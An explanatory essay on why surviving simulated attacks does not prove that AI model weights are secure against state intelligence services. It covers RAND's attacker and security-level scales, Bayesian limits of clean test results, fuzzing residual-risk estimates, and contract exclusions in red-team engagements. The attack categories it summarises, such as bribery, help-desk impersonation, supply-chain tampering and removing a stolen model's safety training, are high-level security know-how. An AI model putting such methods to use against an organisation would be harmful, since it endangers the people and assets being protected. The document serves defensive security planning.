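# Why surviving simulated attackers does not prove security against real states

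## Simulated attackers, state attackers and the claim at issue

A simulated attack is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's computers, buildings or accounts, which the organisation commissions to learn where its defences fail. Banks, armies, software companies and developers of advanced AI do this routinely. When the hired attackers fail to get in, the client tends to cite this as a sign of strong security. How strong a sign it is depends on whom the client fears. It is good evidence that the client can keep out a teenager with a downloaded hacking toolkit, but it may be very weak evidence that the client can keep out the intelligence service of a major power, which can spend years on a single target.

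### Why a state would steal model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described them as massive matrices stored mostly in data centres, though some researchers still kept copies on their laptops. The files for the largest models are terabytes in size.

Stealing a model's weights saves a great deal of money. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, compared the costs of training and running models in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Those models are old now, but nearly all the expense still comes before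 the weights exist, and a thief avoids it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, before counting talent and infrastructure.

A state may care more about what the model can do than about the money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the company said could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding ..." (quoted in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). A spy agency holding the weights of such a model could run it on its own machines, where no company could monitor its use. It could also remove the safety training, as Thiergart pointed out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that models able to automate AI research could speed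 up all later AI progress, which gives rival states a strong reason to acquire them or to stop others from having them.

Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. AI companies seem to take the danger seriously. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they were recruiting from the American intelligence services to defend themselves against foreign ones.

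### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

"We had our security tested" can describe very different exercises.

A vulnerability scan is an automated check of machines against a list of known flaws. It is cheap and finds only what is on the list, but RAND noted in 2024 that automated scans found known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40 percent of websites. A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed part of a system. People carry it out with tools, and they usually prove a weakness by exploiting it. A red team is an authorised team that pursues a goal as an attacker would, usually without the defenders' knowledge. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats imitating a real adversary as the defining feature of red teaming.

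Suppose an AI company runs a public web server and keeps its weights in a data centre elsewhere. A scan shows that the server's software is two versions out of date. A penetration tester hired to examine the server shows that an outsider can use the old software to run commands on the server. A red team told to get the weights might ignore the server, call the help desk posing as a researcher who has lost a phone, and log in as that researcher.

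The term "red team" has a second meaning in AI, where it often refers to people who try to make a model say or do harmful things. The two communities barely overlap. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a network or exploiting ordinary software. So a developer's statement that red teams spent months on a new model may have no bearing on whether anyone could steal it. From here on, "red team" refers only to people who attack an organisation's defences.

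In these exercises, the rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may do, to whom, when and how. The scope is the set of systems, people and places they may attack. A white card is a ruling that testers may act as if they had a capability or access they did not obtain themselves. For example, the client might give them an employee's password on the first day to save the weeks it would take to steal one. A stand-in target is a file, system or flag that testers attack in place of the real asset, since a company may not want contractors taking its actual weights. A clean result is a test that ends without the testers reaching their goal, even if they found dozens of flaws along the way.

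### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Calling a team "strong" means little without a scale. RAND built one from the literature and interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both sets of definitions, so the scale is still in use.

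| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching defence, in RAND's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: "can likely thwart" them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: "can likely thwart most" of them |
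| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, fewer resources but real access | SL3: "can likely thwart" them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | SL4: "can likely thwart most" of them |
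| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | All of that, plus state-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

The classes describe operations, and one government can run operations of very different sizes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. "Secure against nation-states" is therefore ambiguous. A company could hold off a state's routine attempts for years and learn little about what would happen if its weights became that state's first priority. The step from OC4 to OC5 also brings the largest increase in people on the scale and multiplies the budget by a hundred.

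RAND writes that a system at SL3 or SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker, which is a statement about odds. For SL5 it writes only that the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, which is a statement about what someone could credibly claim. RAND had reason to be cautious, because it judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and so had no finished example to point to. It sets out each level as a list of measures that experts estimated to be the minimum (two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5), with tests by outsiders from SL2 upwards. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below SL3.

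The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Secrecy probably explains part of the disagreement. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone reasoning from published cases is using a skewed sample. A company that presents a clean result against simulated attackers as proof of security against states is taking a side in this disagreement.

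The fullest attempt so far to design for the most capable attacker comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads and that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. Its draft standard of March 2026 plans for an attacker with the equivalent of about 1,000 experts, whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known and who can work on one operation for years and spend up to $1 billion on it. The attacker also has state infrastructure and access developed over decades. These numbers match RAND's definition of OC5 almost word for word, so they are not an independent estimate, but they do show what practitioners think they must plan for. Thiergart and colleagues also consider sabotage as well as theft, and list insiders, tampered supplies and physical intrusion alongside network attacks.

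### The nine categories of attack

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. The number of vectors in each category is in brackets.

- Running unauthorized code (4): making a machine execute the attacker's commands, often through a zero-day, a software or hardware flaw unknown to the maker, so that no fix exists yet.
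- Compromising existing credentials (4): tricking people out of passwords, guessing them, or finding them lying about.
- Undermining the access control system itself (4): breaking the encryption or the login software, or using a backdoor that someone built into it.
- Bypassing the primary security system altogether (3): exploiting a wrong setting, say, or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine.
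- AI-specific attack vectors (5): attacking machine-learning software, or reconstructing a model from its answers.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3): wiretaps, reading a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions, reaching machines that have no outside connection.
- Unauthorized physical access to systems (7): everything from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
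- Supply chain attacks (3): coming in through a supplier's equipment, code or staff.
- Human intelligence (5): bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired.

Close-access operations need people or equipment physically near the target. They include most of the physical attacks listed above and some of the eavesdropping. Hardware interdiction, which means intercepting and altering equipment on its way to a buyer, is a supply chain attack.

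The first four categories cover hacking in the everyday sense and contain 15 of the 38 vectors. Another 18 involve eavesdropping, physical access, the supply chain or human intelligence. The experts largely agreed on how feasible the everyday hacking is, but their views on those 18 vectors varied widely. RAND also found eight vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and probably feasible for OC4 or OC5. A private team with the capacity of a good criminal gang presumably could not carry out those eight, even if the client asked it to.

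Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. RAND notes that money spent on keeping out unauthorized code does not offset the risk of an engineer who can be bribed. Tests are limited in the same way. A team that attacks the network for a month without getting in has learned something about the network, but not whether an engineer would take a bribe.

### The inference from a failed test

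The claim at issue is short: a strong team tried and failed, so a state would fail. As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. It needs a premise in the middle, which people who make the claim seldom spell out:

1. A strong team tried to reach the weights and failed.
2. A state would have no advantage over that team that could change the outcome.
3. So a state would fail too.

If ten skilled people spend weeks attacking a company and fail to break in, the company probably has no obvious weaknesses, and many less capable attackers would fail too. But RAND's classes are cumulative, with each including all the capacities of the ones below it. If ten contractors can break in, a thousand state operatives could as well. The contractors' failure does not show that the operatives would also fail unless the second premise is true, which requires the test to match the feared attack in four respects.

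- Resources: the testers had people, time, money and tools comparable to the state's.
- Permitted methods: the testers could do what the state would do. If the rules of engagement forbid bribing an engineer, the test holds no information on whether a bribe would work.
- Routes tried: the testers used that freedom. A team with permission to attack by every route may still spend its whole engagement on one.
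- Target: what they attacked was as hard to reach and carry off as the real weights, and no harder.

One serious mismatch is enough to break the inference, however good the other three look, and the sections that follow check each in turn.

Even if simulated attackers perfectly matched a state's, a company could pass the test by luck, because one attempt can fail where the next succeeds. How much a pass shows depends on the test's detection power, which is the chance that it would have found a way in if one existed. When that chance is low, the test will probably find nothing whether or not the company is secure.

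## How far a clean result is evidence that no way in exists

A clean result is stronger evidence that no way in exists the more likely the test was to find one if it did. Someone who empties every drawer in a small flat without finding the lost keys has good reason to think they are somewhere else, but someone who only glances in from the doorway has almost none, because the keys could easily be there unseen. With a figure for a test's detection power, meaning its probability of finding a way in if one exists, anyone can calculate how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

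### Updating on one clean result

Call p the probability, before the test, that a usable path to the weights exists, and call d the detection power. A clean result can come about in two ways. A path may exist and the team may miss it, which has probability p(1 − d). Or there may be no path, which has probability 1 − p, and then the test always ends clean. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a path exists despite the clean result, which is the share of all clean results that come from missed paths:

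P(path exists | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 70%, 700 out of 1,000 companies have a usable path. These inputs, like those in the later calculations, are illustrative.

| Detection power | Have a path, team gets in | Have a path, team misses it | Have no path | Chance of a path after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 630 | 70 | 300 | 70 / 370 = 19% |
| 30% | 210 | 490 | 300 | 490 / 790 = 62% |
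| 5% | 35 | 665 | 300 | 665 / 965 = 69% |

A clean result from the test with 90% power lowers the estimate a lot, but one from the test with 5% power lowers it by only one percentage point, so a board that was worried before that test should be about as worried afterwards. A clean result multiplies the odds that a path exists by 1 − d, where d is the test's detection power. Getting from 70% down to 5% with a single test would take a detection power of about 98%.

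The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A company that starts at 20% and runs the 5% test ends at 19%, the same figure that the strong test produced from a much higher starting estimate. Anyone who hears only the final figure cannot tell whether it came from the testing or from the company's prior optimism.

Detection power also depends on which attacker the client has in mind. Suppose a team of contractors would find nine in ten of the paths open to a criminal gang, but only one in twenty of the paths open only to a state, such as an altered circuit board. If the chance that a path exists is 70% for each kind before the test, a clean result lowers it to 19% for the gang's paths but only to 69% for the state's, so a company asked about states would be wrong to quote the 19%.

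Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, argues that people must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system, which supports a high starting estimate. One of his examples is the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, where a single contestant broke all four major web browsers, including Chrome, although Google has a dedicated red team that many consider the best in the world. If the starting estimate is 99%, a clean result from a test with 90% power lowers it only to 91%. However, other layers of defence may stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in one program from reaching the weights, so the estimate for a complete path can reasonably be lower than the estimate for a flaw. How much lower depends on the company's design.

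### Ten clean tests in a row

A company might hire a new team every year and pass ten times in a row. If each attempt had the same chance q of succeeding, independently of the others, all ten would fail with probability (1 − q)^10. That probability is 5% when q is about 26%, and lower for any higher q, so ten clean tests give a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the success rate per attempt. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 clean tests, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. No company could plausibly commission that many full exercises from human teams, though AI-run trials are cheaper to repeat.

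The best guess of the next team's chance of getting in is lower than the 26% bound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a standard rule for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate. After n successes in n trials, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten successful defences that is 11/12, which leaves the next team about an 8% chance. But a persistent attacker will try more than once, and at 26% per attempt, four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time.

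All of this holds only for attackers drawn from the same population as the testers. Ten failed attempts by contractors put an upper bound on the chance that an eleventh contractor would succeed, but not on the chance that an intelligence service would.

Independence is a strong assumption even among contractors. Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions will not all fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found a gain in reliability, but much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

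The same goes for attack paths. Suppose half of the paths that might exist are easy, so that any team has a 90% chance of finding each one, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Each team then has a 47.5% chance of finding an existing path. Because teams would keep missing the same hard paths, five teams would all miss an existing path 39% of the time, and five clean results would lower the 70% estimate that a path exists only to 47%. The first clean result would lower it to 55%, and the other four together would lower it by only eight more percentage points. If misses were independent, all five teams would miss an existing path only 4% of the time, and the estimate would fall to about 9%.

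Besides facing the same difficult task, real teams may have learned the same methods, use the same public tools and work under nearly the same contract. If the contract rules out a route, no team can detect a way in along it, however many times the test is repeated. Repairs add to the problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when engineers fix each fault as it appears, the faults that appear most often are removed first, so later testing finds less and less. After ten years of testing and fixing, the remaining paths are disproportionately ones that such teams do not find.

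### Routes the testers left alone

RAND sorts attacks into nine categories. If each is a separate route with an independent 10% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%. If the company tests four routes and closes them completely, there is still a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) that at least one of the other five is open.

A clean result lowers the overall chance that a way in exists by less than closing a route does. If the testers attack the same four routes with a detection power of 30% and find nothing, that chance falls only from 61% to 56%.

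These figures assume an attacker who can find whichever route is open. An attacker who picked one route at random would have had a 10% chance at the start and under 6% after the company closed four routes, a cut of almost half. Closing those routes cuts the chances of an attacker who can search first by only a third. A state with time to study its target is much closer to the attacker who can search.

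Assuming that the routes are independent is probably too pessimistic. A company that is careful with its network may also be careful about whom it hires, so a clean network test would be some evidence about its staff. At the extreme, if all nine routes are open together or closed together, the chance of a way in starts at 10%, and a strong test of one route is equally strong evidence about the rest. Anyone who offers a network test as reassurance about bribery is relying on such a link. It may be weak, since different people usually run the two defences and money spent on one could have gone to the other.

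### Observations that cannot settle the question

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs". The Bayesian formula has the same asymmetry. A genuine break-in raises the probability that a path exists to 100%, however weak the test was, while a clean result only lowers the odds by a factor that depends on the test's detection power. The asymmetry matters even more against an attacker who chooses where to strike, because that attacker needs only one path to work, and only once.

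A clean result can also mislead people who distrust security claims. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack refutes the statement "this system is secure", but no observation can refute "this system is insecure". A year without a break-in doesn't rule out one the next year, so a prediction that a break-in will happen can't be proven false unless it has a time limit. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but no number of further years without incident would disprove the warning that it will be guessed.

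Adding "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" to the warning does not help. Herley objects that such a condition is so elastic that nobody can ever show it has been met.

The claim that "a top intelligence service could get in if it really wanted to" may well be true, but no defence that a company could build and no test that it could pass would count against it. Herley's remedy for such claims is to state their conditions explicitly, and optimists can use it too. For example, they could claim that ten experienced professionals with $1 million and six months, free to attack the network and to deceive staff by telephone, will not copy the weights. A test could show this to be false by a known date. If the claim survives, the two sides can argue specifically about how far a state's resources and methods exceed those in the claim.

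Herley also explains why a lack of past attacks through one route is poor evidence of what an adversary who can choose between routes will do. Attackers may leave a weakness alone because they have not found it, or because another way to the same target is easier. Once a company closes the easier way, the harder one may become the best available. But changing plans also takes attackers effort. Herley argues that probabilities become very useful in practice once an analyst assumes realistic limits on attackers' knowledge, abilities and resources. A strategic opponent makes these probabilities harder to estimate, but estimating them is still worthwhile.

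### Very high reliability and the limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem. Regulators wanted critical systems on civil airliners to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free testing would justify believing that a program met that standard.

"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" models failures as arriving at random at an unknown, constant rate. For an observer with no prior knowledge of that rate, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Even odds of a billion more hours would require a billion hours already observed without failure, or about 114,000 years. In one example, engineers want a median of a million hours before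 the first failure but will test for only a thousand. They can conclude from the test that the program meets this target only if they essentially believed it did before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and found that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made far longer tests feasible, but other doubts then dominated, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

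The point about prior belief also applies to attackers. If a company has withstood four weeks of continuous attack and nothing else is known about it, the formula gives it about a 4% chance of withstanding two more years of the same attack. Most people would put the figure higher because they know something about the company's design and staff. That may be reasonable, but then their confidence comes from that knowledge, and the four weeks have added little to it.

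Other parts of the argument hold for accidental failures but not for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to predict reliability in one environment from measurements in another. No sample of inputs is representative of an attacker, who is looking for the exceptions. In ordinary use, rare faults do harm roughly in proportion to how often they occur. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, which an ordinary user can tolerate. An attacker who discovers such a fault can trigger it immediately and repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary use is hardly any protection.

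### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers have gone furthest in quantifying clean results. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. When it finds none, testers want to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input will expose a bug.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. Böhme treated each path through a program as a species and ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a widely used image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crashes and had taken 447 paths exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the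 next input would follow a new path, about 7 in a million. Since a new bug would show up as a new path, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input finds a bug. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

Each attempt had a seven-in-a-million chance of finding a new path, but the fuzzer worked so fast that Böhme's software estimated it would find one within about a minute and a half. A tiny chance per attempt is therefore little reassurance when attempts take almost no time.

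Lee and Böhme later showed that Good-Turing can badly overstate the chance of finding something new, partly because it treats pieces of code that always run together as separate discoveries. Their estimator had a median error a fifth as large. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that existing methods tend to underestimate how much of a program a fuzzer could eventually reach, which makes the program look better explored than it is. They suspect that the fuzzer's use of feedback causes this, but for real programs nobody knows the true figure to check the estimates against.

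Modern fuzzers learn from what they have already tried, so their chance of finding a given error rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Human attackers also learn, so a team's success rate in its first month may be a poor predictor of its rate in its second year.

In a footnote, Böhme limits all such figures further, to the inputs that the particular fuzzer can generate. A newer method, from *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez and Diamond, 2025), has the same restriction because it estimates the risk that a bug will appear if the same fuzzer keeps running. For a company that fears an attack by a state, the equivalent figure would be the chance that its own contractors get in next week. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure the chance that someone with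 different tools and ideas gets in.

Open-source software shows how far apart those chances can be. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 new vulnerabilities that one of the company's researchers found in GStreamer, a multimedia framework, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. The fuzzers were exercising only about 19% of the code. Coverage of Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, was a respectable 60%. But the document viewer built on Poppler also came with a library for an old file format that the fuzzing had left out, and a flaw there let an attacker take over the machine of anyone who opened a malicious file. Some projects that had signed up for fuzzing were not being fuzzed because their software failed to build. If their developers took the lack of bug reports for a clean result, they were relying on a test that could not detect any flaws.

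Tests can also run a flawed piece of code many times without exposing the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, one of the most heavily tested video libraries. According to VentureBeat, citing Anthropic, fuzzers had run the flawed code 5 million times without triggering the flaw. Triggering it took a single video frame divided into 65,536 slices, while real videos use a handful. Random changes to ordinary files would almost never produce such a frame, but someone who understood the code could build one on purpose. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack, but every earlier fuzzer and reviewer had missed it, and it was found by a different kind of search. States that spend years developing their own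 methods presumably search differently too, so they might find flaws that simulated attackers miss.

### Are tests worth anything, then?

If a clean result from a weak test is no evidence that a system is secure, and nobody can show that a test was strong, one could conclude that tests are a waste of money.

A clean result from a test with 90% detection power cut the chance of an open path from 70% to 19%, which is a large change. Many real tests may well have that much power against amateurs and ordinary criminals, who attack companies far more often than top intelligence services do. But a company goes wrong if it applies the 19% figure to an attacker for whom the test's power is closer to 5%.

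Tests that find a way in are also useful, because the company can close each path the testers find. Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net. Some fish will always slip through, but the net is still useful, and each fish that escapes shows where to mend it. He recommends that defenders keep looking for evidence against their own security and, whenever they find a flaw, fix both the flaw and the method that missed it. A red team that reports only "we did not get in" gives its client little it can use. If the team also lists what it tried, how far each attempt got and what stopped it, the client can see where detection power was low and spend its next budget there.

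There is also no fixed limit on what testing can establish. Readers often thought Littlewood and Strigini had set one, but they denied this in their 2011 article. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and they wanted engineers to design systems that are easier to test. Clients can also estimate a team's detection power by planting weaknesses before the test and counting how many the team finds. If it finds three out of ten, its power against weaknesses of that sort is probably around 30%, though ten is a small sample. Its power against weaknesses the client never thought to plant remains unknown.

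## Reading the contract: rules of engagement and exclusions

Clients can rarely measure a test's power to detect weaknesses, but anyone who reads the contract can see that it was zero on every route the testers were forbidden to use.

The terms are usually split between a statement of work, which sets out what the testers are supposed to achieve, and the rules of engagement. A widely used template for the rules is in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as SP 800-115. The template has headings for authorised and forbidden systems, working hours, tools, data handling, emergencies and signatures. The US government's purchasing agency, GSA, still lists the guide in a 2025 contract template for penetration tests, *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*.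 Scarfone and colleagues want forbidden activities spelled out so clearly that nobody can misread them, which protects the testers and shows outsiders what the test could not have found.

### Who can give permission

A tester and a criminal may type the same commands, and the legal difference is permission. Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with intent to access a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. It rises to ten years for people who mean to impair a computer or are reckless about doing so, and to life for the most serious cases, such as reckless acts that seriously endanger national security.

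American law is much the same. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who exceed their authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A tester who accesses an excluded server therefore risks prosecution in either country, and would find it hard to claim not to have known the server was off limits after signing the exclusion list.

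In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that a planned legal defence for British testers would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, and only about 300 people held the required accreditation. Foreign intelligence officers, however, need only their own government's permission.

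Consent has to come from someone entitled to control the access, and for many routes to the weights that person is not the client.

An AI developer that rents machines can let testers attack the software it runs on them, but not the cloud provider's control software, which runs underneath and also serves other customers. Scarfone and colleagues write that when someone else owns part of a client's network, the owner usually has to agree to the test in writing, and that machines shared between organisations raise the same problem. Without that agreement, a clean result can't support the claim that the model weights would stay safe if attackers broke into the provider.

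**Landlords.** A tenant may control its own offices but not the lobby, the loading dock or the building's door locks. Mistakes about who controls a building can lead to arrest, as happened to two testers at an Iowa courthouse in 2019. If the landlord has not agreed to the test, the client cannot claim that an intruder could not get in through the shared parts of the building.

An employer can authorise attacks on work accounts and company laptops, but not on an engineer's own phone, home router or private email, or on the family's devices. So a test that finds no weaknesses doesn't show whether someone could get a work password from a home computer.

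GitLab, whose platform developers use to store and build software, publishes its red team's rules. The April 2024 version of its *Red Team Rules of Engagement* put even company-owned laptops out of scope unless the person using one had volunteered it. On a volunteer's laptop, the team could look for company passwords and use them to go further into the network, but it could not access the camera, the microphone, the home network or anything personal.

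Moberly (2023), in *Draft*, a proposal to bring laptops into scope, explained that GitLab had excluded them when they had no specialised security monitoring, because there seemed little point in simulating attacks that nobody had the tools to detect. This was sensible for a training programme, but it meant that the team didn't test laptops when they were least well defended. Moberly also listed four companies (CircleCI, LastPass, Okta and RSA) that real attackers had broken into through a staff laptop. Clients often postpone testing systems they know are unready, so an excluded route is probably more likely to be open than a tested one.

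### Limits the client chooses

Other limits are the client's own choice, usually to protect staff or keep the business running.

Deception is the most sensitive of these. GitLab's 2024 rules let the team send staff malicious attachments and deceive them by email or on the company's chat system. The team could not deceive anyone by telephone, through social networks or at a personal email address. These limits spare employees from colleagues who pose as friends or recruiters, but a clean result under them is no evidence that the help desk would see through a persuasive caller. GitLab's *Iterate on social engineering* proposed allowing phone calls because real attackers were using them more.

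*Refresh Red Team rules of engagement* (Moberly, 2025) also changed the rules in October 2025. *Minor Red Team handbook clarifications* (Ablett) removed the laptop sign-up link from the team's handbook but kept a list of things the team will not do. Anyone relying on a company's clean result needs the version of the rules that was in force during the test.

Clients normally forbid testers to use bribes or threats. An employer cannot consent to blackmail on an employee's behalf, and a tester who offers a convincing bribe may tempt someone into real misconduct. Passing a test under these rules therefore doesn't show that the organization could withstand an attacker who bribes or threatens staff into helping.

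Testers can break live systems, so a client may exclude some of them from the test. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that is too important to risk, whose name and address go on an exclusion list. At GitLab, testers who suspect they have affected live services must suspend the activity and tell the colleagues who know about the exercise. In an AI company, the machines that hold the model weights are obvious candidates for exclusion, since a fault there could cut off customers or ruin an expensive training run. If the company excludes them, it can't use the test to claim that they would withstand an attacker who reached them.

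A cautious client may forbid testers from copying sensitive files, because the copies would have to be stored safely and deleted afterwards. But then the test can't show whether anyone would notice several terabytes leaving the network. *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026), from the security firm SpecterOps, describes an objective the firm sometimes uses, in which testers do take a large volume of data out of a sensitive system to find out whether the defenders can respond in time.

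The timing of a test matters because defenders are not always at work. GitLab's team tries not to trigger emergency call-outs outside business hours, so it generally doesn't attack on weekends or worldwide holidays. This spares the people on call, but the client doesn't learn how well they would respond on a holiday, when a real attacker could choose to strike.

Stop conditions need an especially careful reading because they can turn a partial success into a clean result. According to GitLab's *Red Team Stealth Operations*, operations with a fixed timetable often end when the defenders make a significant detection, so that everyone can study the response. The company also runs continuous operations, in which a team that gets caught regroups and tries something else. A clean result from a fixed-timetable operation shows that the defenders stopped one attempt, and only continuous operations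 provide evidence about an attacker who comes back. Some clients also stop a test when the testers reach a certain level of access, because the next step could do damage, and it would be wrong to call such a test a failure to break in.

The last thing to check is which defenders knew about the test. GitLab tells only a small group of "trusted participants", and its *How the Red Team Operates* describes a policy of neither confirming nor denying the red team's involvement to other staff. But under the 2024 rules, at least one incident response leader had to approve each stealth operation in advance. When a senior member of the security staff asked in the designated channel whether some activity was the red team's, the testers paused until there was a definite answer.

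If all the defenders know the test dates, they are probably more alert than usual, so a clean result is weaker evidence about an ordinary week. However, some arrangements make the testers' job easier. Scarfone and colleagues mention that administrators can set their monitoring tools to ignore the testers' addresses. If the testers still fail, the other defences worked without help from monitoring, so the result is stronger evidence about those defences but no evidence about the monitoring.

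### Objectives that rule things out

A contract can also narrow a test by setting the wrong goal, even if it forbids nothing. SpecterOps gives as a weak objective to "obtain domain administrator credentials", meaning the passwords of an account that controls a company's whole Windows network. A stronger objective is to find out whether an attacker with an ordinary workstation could reach confidential customer data. Administrator access is one way to reach that data, but often not the only one. Testers who focus on the credentials may fail to get them even when an ordinary account can open the data.

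Very loose objectives cause different problems. SpecterOps describes one engagement with a scope so broad that the client's managers had different ideas afterwards about what it was meant to prove. In another, the client's systems changed so fast that several of the testers' early attack paths were irrelevant before the work ended. In others, the testers lost days to access problems and to deciding what to attack. A client could truthfully say of any of these tests that "everything was in scope", even though the testers might have spent very little time on the route that mattered.

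SpecterOps now builds each engagement around a single primary objective. It sells these engagements, so it has an interest in clients taking the planning seriously, but its reasoning seems right. A specific goal also makes a clean result easier to interpret, because the reader knows what the testers were trying to do. However, SpecterOps explains in *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) that its red teams start by default with access inside the client's network, so a clean result usually doesn't show whether outsiders can get in.

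### A one-page agreement, marked up

Larkspur, a hypothetical AI developer, wants to know whether its weights are safe from a state. Its lawyers and engineers agree on the following terms with a testing firm. A careful company might ask for each of these terms.

| Clause in Larkspur's agreement | What a clean result could no longer show |
|---|---|
| **Objective.** Obtain domain administrator credentials on the office network. | That the weights are out of reach. A researcher's ordinary account might open them. |
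| **Scope.** The office network, company email and a practice copy of the training cluster. | That the real cluster has the same settings as the copy. |
| **Exclusions.** The real training cluster, and the server that builds its software, until engineers finish moving it. | That nobody could slip code into the build server and have it run beside the weights. |
| **Third parties.** No testing of the cloud provider, the login provider or contractors. | That the weights would survive a break-in at any of those companies. |
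| **Staff devices.** Laptops of staff who volunteer. No personal devices, homes or relatives. | That the least careful engineer's laptop is safe, since that engineer may not have volunteered. |
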